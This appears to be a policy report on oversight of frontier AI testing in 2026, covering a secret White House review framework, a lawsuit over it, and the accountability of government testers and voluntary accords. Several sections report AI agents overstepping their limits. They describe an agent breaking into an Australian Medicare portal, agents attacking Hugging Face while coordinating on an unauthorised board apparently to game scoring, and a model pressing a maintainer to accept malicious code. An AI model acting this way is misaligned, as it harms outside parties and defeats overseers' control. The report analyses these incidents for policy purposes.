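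The executive order of June 2026 left officials to write the detailed rules of the pre-release review, known as the framework. On 3 August an unnamed White House official said they had finished the framework on time. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

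Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies that might take part would know the framework's details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies went to Washington to go through it.

Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still evolving, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). But an unnamed official had reportedly accepted that the framework was not classified. The official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the framework.

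Critics on the left and right objected. Neil Chilson, who runs AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, called the decision disappointing. On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepted that some portions might be withheld for security or confidentiality, but said the government had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

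The White House did not publish the framework. In early October, two Democratic senators wrote to administration officials to ask how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, tried to get the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. On 7 August it wrote to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

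Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) covered the framework's full text, the legal authority for it, and the companies taking part or invited to take part. It also covered the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the administration launched in July to help AI companies and the government find and fix software vulnerabilities. Protect Democracy said in the complaint that it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or the threshold for covered models.

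The agencies made little progress on the requests in the first few weeks. The cyber director's office said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office would not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked for the text in the body of an email. The Treasury and the Commerce Department had not acknowledged the requests by 1 September, according to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a statement by the lawyer who sent them.

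Protect Democracy sued that day and asked the court to speed up the case. It argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that winning later would be of little use, because new models were already going through the review under rules that outsiders could not examine in time. Congress also had to decide by 30 September whether to renew the legal protections for companies that share information with GOLD EAGLE, and had not seen the terms.

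The first release came within two weeks: 132 pages from the science office, nearly all of them blacked out. They revealed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

The two sides then reached an agreement on producing records, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories. On 30 October the cyber director's office replied for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and would release none of them, even in part. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the little-known news site Bot Mutiny, gives the most detailed account of the letter. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*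 also reported the refusal.

| Records withheld | Length and date | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages, 31 July 2026 | National security; a 2015 cybersecurity law; privileged communications |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 pages, 24 May 2026 | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model early | 46 pages, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

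#### How strong the government's grounds are

The government's case for secrecy is strongest for the 28 messages. Officials said they had drawn the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that the companies submitted. A list of organisations holding an unreleased model that is very good at hacking would also interest criminals and foreign spies, who could try to steal the model from the partner with the weakest security.

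The case for withholding the framework is weaker. Officials argued that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". But the national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and Protect Democracy pointed out that the executive order classifies only the benchmarking, not the framework. Officials may have classified the framework after 3 August, or the official who spoke to Axios may have been wrong. American judges usually defer to the government on national security, so the claim could succeed anyway.

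The claim of privilege, which covers presidential communications, legal advice and internal deliberation, has a similar problem. The protection for deliberation is meant for advice that officials give before a decision, not the decision itself, and officials had already called the framework finished and shown it to companies. The government could reply that the document was still changing, since Forlini described the version that companies reviewed on 4 August as the current draft, but that would be awkward to argue if companies were already following the draft.

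The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act also does not seem to cover the framework. It mainly protects information about threats and defences that companies and the government share with each other, whereas the framework is a set of procedures.

The refusal does not necessarily break the September agreement. Protect Democracy had asked the court for records that were not exempt and an index explaining anything the agencies withheld, and it got an index. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for refusing.

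#### What the refusal revealed

The index shows that the framework is only seven pages long, so it probably leaves a good deal to officials' judgment. The first message about trusted partners dates from 25 June, so officials were already deciding who could have early access to a powerful model five weeks before they finished the rules for doing so. The last message is from 17 September, which suggests that the review was in regular use by then.

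The government offered only one record on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, a draft executive order that predates both. There may be no separate legal analysis of the framework, though the search could have missed one. A truly voluntary scheme needs little legal authority, so this gap in the records matters most if companies feel unable to refuse.

### Where outsiders get their information

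With so much withheld, outsiders mostly rely on developers' own reports, testers' publications and leaks.

Developers publish a report called a system card with most major models. It describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and sometimes mentions government testing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is typical. A short passage states that the American and British institutes tested the model before release and lists the subjects they examined: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and the model's ability to act on its own.

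A reader can learn from this passage that the tests happened and roughly what they were about, but not what they found, how long the testers had, whether they could switch off the safeguards, or whether Anthropic changed anything afterwards. The developer writes the card, so it can leave out a finding it dislikes. Still, a card is decent evidence that a test took place, because the institute could easily contradict a false claim.

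The testers' own reports are usually better. AISI's report on Mythos Preview described the limits of the test as well as the scores, so readers could judge how much the scores meant. AISI also published its unwelcome findings about GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't publish only what suits the companies. But AISI chooses which results to release, and readers cannot know how typical the published results are without a list of its tests.

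Serious incidents have produced the fullest disclosure. On 26 August 2026 OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on how its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The same day METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Protect Democracy contrasted this openness with the government's secrecy about its own evaluations. The comparison is fair, although OpenAI had a strong reason to explain an attack that was already public.

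Leaks fill some of the remaining gaps, but they are hard to rely on. Within a day of the August meeting in Washington, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models, whose weights anyone can download. The Daily Signal reported the same day that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. Both reports may have been right, but a small developer would have struggled to plan a release around them.

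### Whether the secrecy is justified

Some secrecy is necessary. Developers could train a model to do well on a public benchmark, or to do badly if a high score would bring a review. A detailed account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack could help someone else do the same. Companies also need to know that their trade secrets will not end up in a public report. These reasons justify keeping the test questions, the classified threshold, dangerous results and unfixed flaws secret, but not the existence of a test or the procedure for arranging one.

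Whether secrecy is needed for candour is harder to judge. Companies may tell testers more, and sooner, if they expect the conversation to stay private. This matters more under a voluntary agreement than under a law, because a company that regrets its openness can stop cooperating. Anthropic's cooperation with AISI's published investigation of the July 2026 incident is some evidence that publication doesn't discourage openness. But the company released Mythos 5.1 without an AISI test only weeks after the incident became public, though there is no evidence that the publicity was the reason.

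The main drawback of secrecy is that nobody outside can check the quality of the testing. In the same incident, outsiders could criticise AISI's lack of monitoring and its mistaken instructions to the models only because the institute had described them. An equally bad mistake in a classified American test might never become public, and officials might go on trusting the result. Independent evaluators also can't tell whether the government already tests for behaviour like the Hugging Face attack, so they may duplicate its work or skip tests they wrongly assume it has run.

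In an August 2026 essay, Jake Taylor, CAISI's founding director, called for public, standardised testing tools and argued that trusted, independent standards were worth any risk from disclosing them. El-Mallawany cited the essay in support of the lawsuit. Taylor's argument seems right for general methods, but less so for the specific questions in a test of weapons knowledge.

Secrecy may also help large companies against smaller ones. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies that have read the framework are the big ones, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The coalition behind the September letter worried that this could entrench the largest companies' models. A small developer far from the frontier probably loses little for now, since the review would not cover its models. A company that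 is catching up is at a greater disadvantage, because it must plan a launch without knowing how the government might delay it or how its customers could become trusted partners.

There is also a risk of favouritism. Protect Democracy's request cited Wall Street Journal reporting that President Trump takes a close personal interest in how much companies donate to his political interests. The request offered no evidence that donations had affected any decision about AI models. But if officials keep both the criteria and the partners' names secret, an honest official cannot prove that the choices were fair.

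### What governments could publish safely

Both governments could release a good deal more without helping an attacker or exposing a trade secret:

- **The procedure for the pre-release review.** This would include who decides, how long each step takes, how a company can object and what makes an organisation eligible to be a trusted partner. Officials could black out the threshold and anything about the benchmark.
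- **The legal basis for the review.** A statement of which laws officials rely on contains nothing that a hacker could use.
- **The names of participating companies.** NIST already names the developers that have signed agreements with CAISI, and the White House published the signatures on its voluntary safety pact in September.
- **A list of tested models, once they are public.** Each entry could include the dates of access, whether the testers had the final version, and whether the safeguards were on or off.
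- **The number of serious findings and how many the developer fixed before release.** Britain has already given rough totals of fixes for OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could presumably publish such figures regularly, alongside the number left unfixed.

Other items could be published after a delay. Testers could describe a security flaw once the developer had fixed it, as is normal in software security. The White House could publish the number of trusted partners in each industry without naming them. It could also publish the text of CAISI's agreements with commercial details removed.

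A regular list would have some drawbacks for companies and ministers, since it would show which developers had refused a test and how often testers had only a few days with a model. A developer that expected bad publicity might leave the arrangement, although it would then have to explain why it was not on the list.

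## Who answers for the testing and its results

Someone is accountable when they have a duty, someone else can demand an explanation of how they carried it out, and consequences can follow if the explanation is poor. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a similar account by the political scientist Mark Bovens and finds all three elements in the American regulation of medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration reviews the evidence on a device before it goes on sale and publishes summaries of its decisions. Advisory committees and Congress can examine those decisions, and the agency can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation.

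Rost rates AISI "adequate" on accountability and the AI companies' voluntary pledges "failing", but accepts that other analysts might judge differently. AISI's rating rests mainly on how it accounts for its own work, through published reports and questions in Parliament. Rost rates AISI "failing" on a separate measure, whether anyone outside can correct or halt the AI system, because AISI cannot require changes to a model or block a release. Developers therefore answer to hardly anyone for how they use AISI's work.

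### The missing links

The table follows the chain for the main decisions under a company agreement, using the five published texts.

| Decision | Duty in the agreement | Who can demand an explanation | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer submits a model | None, except Google DeepMind's promise of access | The tester and ministers, though the developer need not reply | Bad publicity |
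| Whether the developer acts on a finding | None | The tester and ministers, though the developer need not reply | Bad publicity |
| How the tester runs a test | No standard | Ministers and legislators | A change of budget, leadership or mandate |
| Whether the tester tests a model at all | None | Ministers and legislators | Political criticism |
| How to help someone harmed during a test | None | A court, if general law gives the person a claim | Damages or a court order |

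The most serious gap is that companies have no duty to act on the findings. AISI saw GPT-6 Astra carry out simulated supply-chain attacks before OpenAI released it, but OpenAI was not required to reply in writing, let alone delay the release.

Testers have no agreed standard to meet either. AISI ran its July 2026 hacking test without monitoring it, and Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Experts could call this a mistake, but AISI broke no rule in a published agreement. The agreements also gave no rights to the maintainer whom the model had pressed to accept malicious code, because only the company and the government were parties to them.

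A court would probably not help someone who objected to a decision not to test. Judges in Britain and the United States can review how public bodies use their powers, but they are reluctant to order an agency to do something that no law requires. A claimant might not know there was a decision to challenge because, as Rost points out, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses AISI access to a model before release.

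### How independent the testers are

CAISI's independence became a public question in autumn 2026. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News on 8 November, CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

It fits an earlier report by The Information, which Reuters relayed on 12 October, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leadership needed to be closer to the White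 House's decisions on AI.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. It said in a statement that President Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned his science advisers to write a report on AI risks. The statement does not explain who could change or hold back a CAISI finding.

Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press did not report a case of this, but CAISI had already stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and Congress began asking why in August. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. This hope is reasonable, since the center's budget is small and its testing is of little use if people in power ignore it.

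The informality is a problem even if nobody interferes with a result. Lutnick is still formally responsible for CAISI, so Congress would normally question his department. If the real instructions come from Kratsios and Cairncross, Lutnick can say that he did not give them, and the White House can say that it does not run the center. Cairncross's office has other interests in the testing. It asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI in September, and it refused to release the records on the secret pre-release review.

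#### One department with several interests

AISI has a different problem. Its parent department, DSIT, also wanted other things from the companies whose models AISI tested. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), Google would explore offering its Gemini models to government departments, Google DeepMind might lend engineers to the government's own AI development team, and the company would give AISI access to its frontier models. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, signed the memorandum covering all three arrangements.

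Suppose AISI then found a serious fault in Gemini. Publishing the finding could embarrass a department that had endorsed Google's plans for Gemini in government offices and schools. Even if officials did not suppress the report, they could delay it or ask for milder wording.

Besides agreeing to terms on fair procurement, the parties to the memorandum state that they have "no intent" to do anything that could create an organisational conflict of interest over future purchases. These safeguards all concern purchasing, so they mainly protect Google's competitors. The memorandum does not separate AISI's testers from the officials who deal with Google, or guarantee that AISI can publish a finding without those officials' approval.

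AISI's record is better than these terms suggest. It published its findings on GPT-6 Astra even though DSIT had a memorandum with OpenAI too, and it has described its own mistakes in detail. But this independence depends on custom. Ministers created AISI without legislation, and they could change its leadership or remit the same way.

### What a parliamentary committee could get from AISI

Legislators can ask the testers to explain themselves, but they may have to wait. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. On 7 September its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had just replied, but the date it proposed fell during the party conference recess, when members would be away.

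In the letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) called this "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for a date in a sitting week and a reply by 15 September.

The complaint was about arranging a meeting, and the delay may have arisen because AISI spent that August investigating the attack by Mythos 5. Still, a committee that waits two months for a meeting date will struggle to question AISI about a model due for release in a week. No statute requires AISI to report to Parliament on its tests, so MPs depend on requesting meetings and questioning ministers.

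Byrne copied the letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who by then held posts in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The British government had reorganised its departments since the memoranda, but the minister who spoke for AISI's access to models still belonged to a department with an interest in promoting business.

### Who had to be told about OpenAI's incidents

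Two incidents at OpenAI in summer 2026 tested whether anyone outside the company would learn that something had gone wrong, which is a more basic part of accountability.

In June an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. According to the company's statement, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending per person on skin medicines in Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it discovered a way into the non-public part of the service, ran commands there and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

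Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the following weeks from emails and text messages released to the Australian Parliament:

- **19 June:** The agent breaches the portal.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
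- **11 September:** Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability.
- **About 19 September:** The prime minister's office, national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute have all learned of the breach.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called OpenAI's delay "utterly unacceptable" but the effects "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

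OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the breach. For up to 54 of those days, the company had not identified what its agent had done. A rule requiring notice within, for example, three days of discovery would have brought the email nearly four weeks earlier, but it would not have made OpenAI discover the breach sooner. To discover breaches sooner, a company has to monitor its agents while they run. OpenAI has since added monitoring that lets staff stop training a model if it goes online in a way it should not.

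#### Whether any agreement required notice

No published agreement required OpenAI to tell Australia about the incident. The Australian Government had memoranda with Anthropic and Microsoft by then, but apparently none with OpenAI. Its memorandum with Anthropic does not require the company to report incidents, so a similar one with OpenAI would not have required it either.

A memorandum could still have helped OpenAI send its warning to the right place. Australia's AI Safety Institute was set up to deal with companies like OpenAI, yet it was among the last to hear. If OpenAI had had a named contact at the institute, the warning might not have sat unread in a public inbox. The Australian–Canadian memorandum gives the two governments 30 days to name such contacts for each other, and an agreement with a company could easily include the same requirement.

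Even then, one contact might not be enough. OpenAI's review found activity affecting four public bodies, two federal and the others in New South Wales and Victoria, so the company had three governments to inform. The activity also varied a good deal. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, for example, the agents failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded seems to have been public already. A workable rule would have to state how serious an incident must be before a company reports it.

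The first notice was also wrong or incomplete about credentials, meaning passwords or similar login details. OpenAI's email of 10 September said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any, but the later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, which is normal after a security breach. But an agency that relied on the first email might not have changed its passwords, so a duty to report should include a duty to correct earlier reports.

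In July other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. In this case OpenAI did have agreements with the British and American governments, but the British memorandum did not require it to tell AISI or anyone else about an incident. The American agreement may require it to tell CAISI, but the text is secret. None of the five published company agreements gives a victim like Hugging Face a right to be warned. Any such duty has to come from another source, such as a private contract or a jurisdiction's incident-reporting and data breach laws.

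#### What happened in Australia afterwards

OpenAI eventually had to explain itself. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and on 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee on AI. Anthropic appeared at the same hearing, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. In November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the government released almost 100 pages of messages, which showed delays inside the government as well as at OpenAI.

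The government also ordered PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which examined how agencies escalate and share such warnings. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and another part of the package covered options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

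Albanese went further the same day, announcing plans for a regulator that could fine frontier AI companies. Its standards would require them to notify the government quickly of incidents, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). None of this is binding yet. The recommendations set no reporting rule or start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reported, and legislation is not due until 2027. In November it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

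Australia's Parliament got testimony and documents through its ordinary powers and political pressure within about two months of the breach becoming public. It could start only after OpenAI had sent its email.

### A lawsuit and outside investigators

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI under general law, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

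A lawsuit can supply the two powers that the memoranda lack most. A court can order a company to hand over documents and make its staff testify, and if the state wins, the court can penalize the company or make it change its conduct. California can also bring the case without the White House's permission and continue it without OpenAI's cooperation.

But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and a case like this may take years, by which time OpenAI will have replaced the models involved several times. The parties may settle before a judge decides what safeguards the company should have had. The case is also about OpenAI's conduct, so it is unlikely to establish whether CAISI or AISI should have caught the problem. General law works best when there is an identifiable victim, so a company that ignored a tester's warning but happened to cause no harm would probably not be held liable.

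Independent investigators are much faster. METR and Redwood Research published their analysis of the Hugging Face attack the month after it happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored. Few judges or legislators could have worked that out from the raw records.

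METR could do this because OpenAI invited it to. It had no right to the records and could not have punished OpenAI for refusing them. A company that dislikes one report can also decline to commission the next. An investigator in that position has some reason to be tactful. Publishing the report partly protects against this, since other experts can criticise it if it looks too favourable.

METR's separate review of AISI's July test may be more useful for judging the testers, because it lets an outside organisation examine the government's conduct as well as the model's behaviour. It is the closest thing to an inspection of a testing body under any of these agreements, but it depends on AISI's consent, which AISI gave only after a test had gone wrong.

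### Whether weak testers get franker cooperation

A serious argument for leaving the testers without power is that a developer may speak more openly to a body that cannot fine it or stop a launch, so adding legal duties could leave the government knowing less. Companies seem comfortable with the present arrangement. By August 2026, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, though a company might also ask for this because it would rather have a well-funded tester without powers than a regulator.

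The record supports part of this argument. Developers have given the testers both models without safeguards and details of their defences, and Anthropic shared its records of the July attack even though the published account embarrassed it. A company that expected the testers to use every admission against it might have had its lawyers respond instead.

The same record is much weaker evidence for the argument when only the company knows about a problem. OpenAI had little to fear from Australia's AI Safety Institute, which had no power over it, but still did not contact the institute first. This is an imperfect test because the two had no close relationship. AISI had a close relationship with Anthropic and no power to punish it, but Anthropic still launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI the model.

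The argument also conflates the power to demand information with the power to punish, but a body can have the first without the second. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates plane crashes and can subpoena evidence, but it does not regulate airlines, and its recommendations are not binding. An AI testing body with similar powers could require companies to report incidents and provide access to records, while leaving fines to another body. Companies might be more guarded with it than they are with AISI today, but they could not legally conceal an incident from it.

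OpenAI, at least, does not seem to think a duty to report would end its cooperation. While apologising for a breach, Kwon told the Australian committee that the company would support a mandatory reporting framework for similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). He had every reason to sound helpful then, so the details of the Australian bill will test that support better.

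## Why companies comply and what happens if they refuse

Developers give unreleased models to testing bodies that have no power over them, explain how their safeguards work and fix flaws that the testers find. No court would order them to do any of this under the published memoranda, so they must have other reasons for doing it.

Companies comply partly because the testing is useful and free. Government experts find flaws that a company would rather fix before criminals exploit them, and their approval can help the company in a dispute. In June 2026, when Anthropic was trying to get two models back on the market, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards on one of them were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

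Governments are also large customers. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which in effect barred federal agencies and contractors from dealing with it. A court has blocked the designation for now. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supports Anthropic in the case, says the designation would otherwise have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. Although the dispute was not about testing, other developers could see from it what they might lose by falling out with the government.

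Refusing can also hurt a company's reputation, but only if the refusal becomes public. Anthropic's decision to launch Mythos 5.1 without an AISI test became embarrassing when the Financial Times reported it.

Companies may also cooperate because they fear legislation. A developer that wants to put off a law has a reason to make voluntary arrangements look sufficient.

Finally, governments have powers that legislators created for other purposes, such as export controls. The US Commerce Department used those controls in June 2026 to force two AI models off the market.

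### When compliance pays

A simple formula shows how these pressures combine. Suppose a company is about to launch a model, and government testers ask it to wait two weeks so they can finish testing. Complying would cost the company *c*. If it refuses, it faces a penalty of *L* with probability *q*.

Refusing also ends its relationship with the testers. That relationship is worth *b* at each later launch, after subtracting the usual costs of cooperating. The company gives the next launch a weight of *δ* (delta), a number between 0 and 1, compared with the present one. Losing the relationship for good therefore costs δb + δ²b + δ³b and so on, which adds up to δb/(1 − δ). The company complies if:

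c ≤ qL + δb/(1 − δ)

The numbers in the table are invented. In every row, *b* is 8 and *δ* is 0.9.

| Situation | Cost of complying (c) | Expected penalty (qL) | Value of future relationship | Total cost of refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak penalty | 100 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 72 | 82 | Refuses |
| Stronger penalty | 100 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 72 | 122 | Complies |
| Stronger penalty, but testers forgive after one missed launch | 100 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 7.2 | 57.2 | Refuses |
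| Weak penalty and forgiving testers, but a cheap request | 15 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 7.2 | 17.2 | Complies |

In the first two rows, the prospect of losing the relationship puts more pressure on the company than the penalty does, even though the relationship is worth only 8 per launch. Most of that pressure disappears if the testers take the company back after one missed launch, because the company then loses only δb, or 7.2.

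Testers will usually agree to work with a company again. AISI could hardly refuse to test Anthropic's next model as punishment for Mythos 5.1, because it would lose access to one of the most capable models in the world. A threat to end the relationship is therefore not very credible, which is probably a bigger weakness in these agreements than the lack of a fine.

The last row fits the record of testing so far, in which companies have made fairly inexpensive fixes but are not known to have delayed a launch.

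The formula leaves some things out. A company that wants outside testing for its own reasons may not see it as a cost. Executives can only guess at *q* and *L*. Someone also has to be able to tell compliance from refusal, which is difficult when the promise is vague.

### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

The best evidence on vague promises comes from eight commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments covered testing, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labelling AI-generated content, public reporting, research on social risks, and work on society's greatest challenges. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

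In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording of the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The researchers used documents available by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports.

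The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, and each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct, so the average does not mean that companies broke half their promises. A company that protected its model weights well but did not disclose how would score zero for weight security, and it might have good security reasons for not disclosing this. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report anything publicly. Some promises were also a poor fit for some signatories, since several of the companies that scored zero for weight security do not mainly develop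 models.

A high score also doesn't show that the promises changed anything. OpenAI may have tested its models before release because it wanted to, in which case it would have scored well without signing. Wang and colleagues accept that it is unclear whether the commitments changed what companies did. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as success, fit the kind of company that signs, and require a public report, for example after six months.

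The White House had not set up any way to monitor the commitments. This makes *q* very small in the formula, because a failure can't be punished if nobody detects it. A company that cared only about the penalty would have had almost no reason to do anything expensive.

### The White House accord of September 2026

In September 2026, President Trump published a successor to those promises, a voluntary pact called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He signed it on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign it.

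According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
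2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no regulatory requirements and has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement.

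The original text had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the president's AI task force and agreed on some dates. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists them, taken from a White House statement. By the time of the meeting, the White House was listing SpaceX in place of xAI, both of which are Elon Musk's companies.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
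|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that its models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises |

These dates improve on the 2023 commitments because anyone will be able to ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. But they mostly concern setting up the oversight system, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. The companies and officials had also not fully defined the "key areas" that the internal controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Semafor. An auditor can find that a company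 meets its own standards even if those standards are low.

The accord also repeats a weakness of the 2023 commitments by applying the same terms to OpenAI and to Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. Because the auditors report to the company's board, outsiders may not learn about a failure unless someone chooses to publish it.

#### Whether the threat of a law helps

According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into "laws or regulations". The threat of legislation adds to the pressure on companies to comply only to the extent that they believe it.

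European carmakers faced a clearer threat of legislation. In 1998 their trade association promised the European Commission that its members would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The Commission had said it would consider legislation if they fell short. Emissions fell, but the industry missed the target. In 2009 the EU passed a law with fines and a limit of 130 grams by 2015. Carmakers met that limit two years early in official tests, though the tests understated emissions on the road.

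This is only one case, and fuel prices and the 2008 recession also affected which cars people bought. But the carmakers had promised a specific number that officials could check every year, so everyone could see they were falling short, and the EU was able to carry out its threat. The AI accord has no such number, and no frontier AI law has had majority support in Congress. American companies therefore have less reason to fear that missing a deadline in January will lead to a law.

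### Why a pledge may not slow a race

A company can keep every promise in the accord and still develop models as fast as it likes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to estimate how much that matters.

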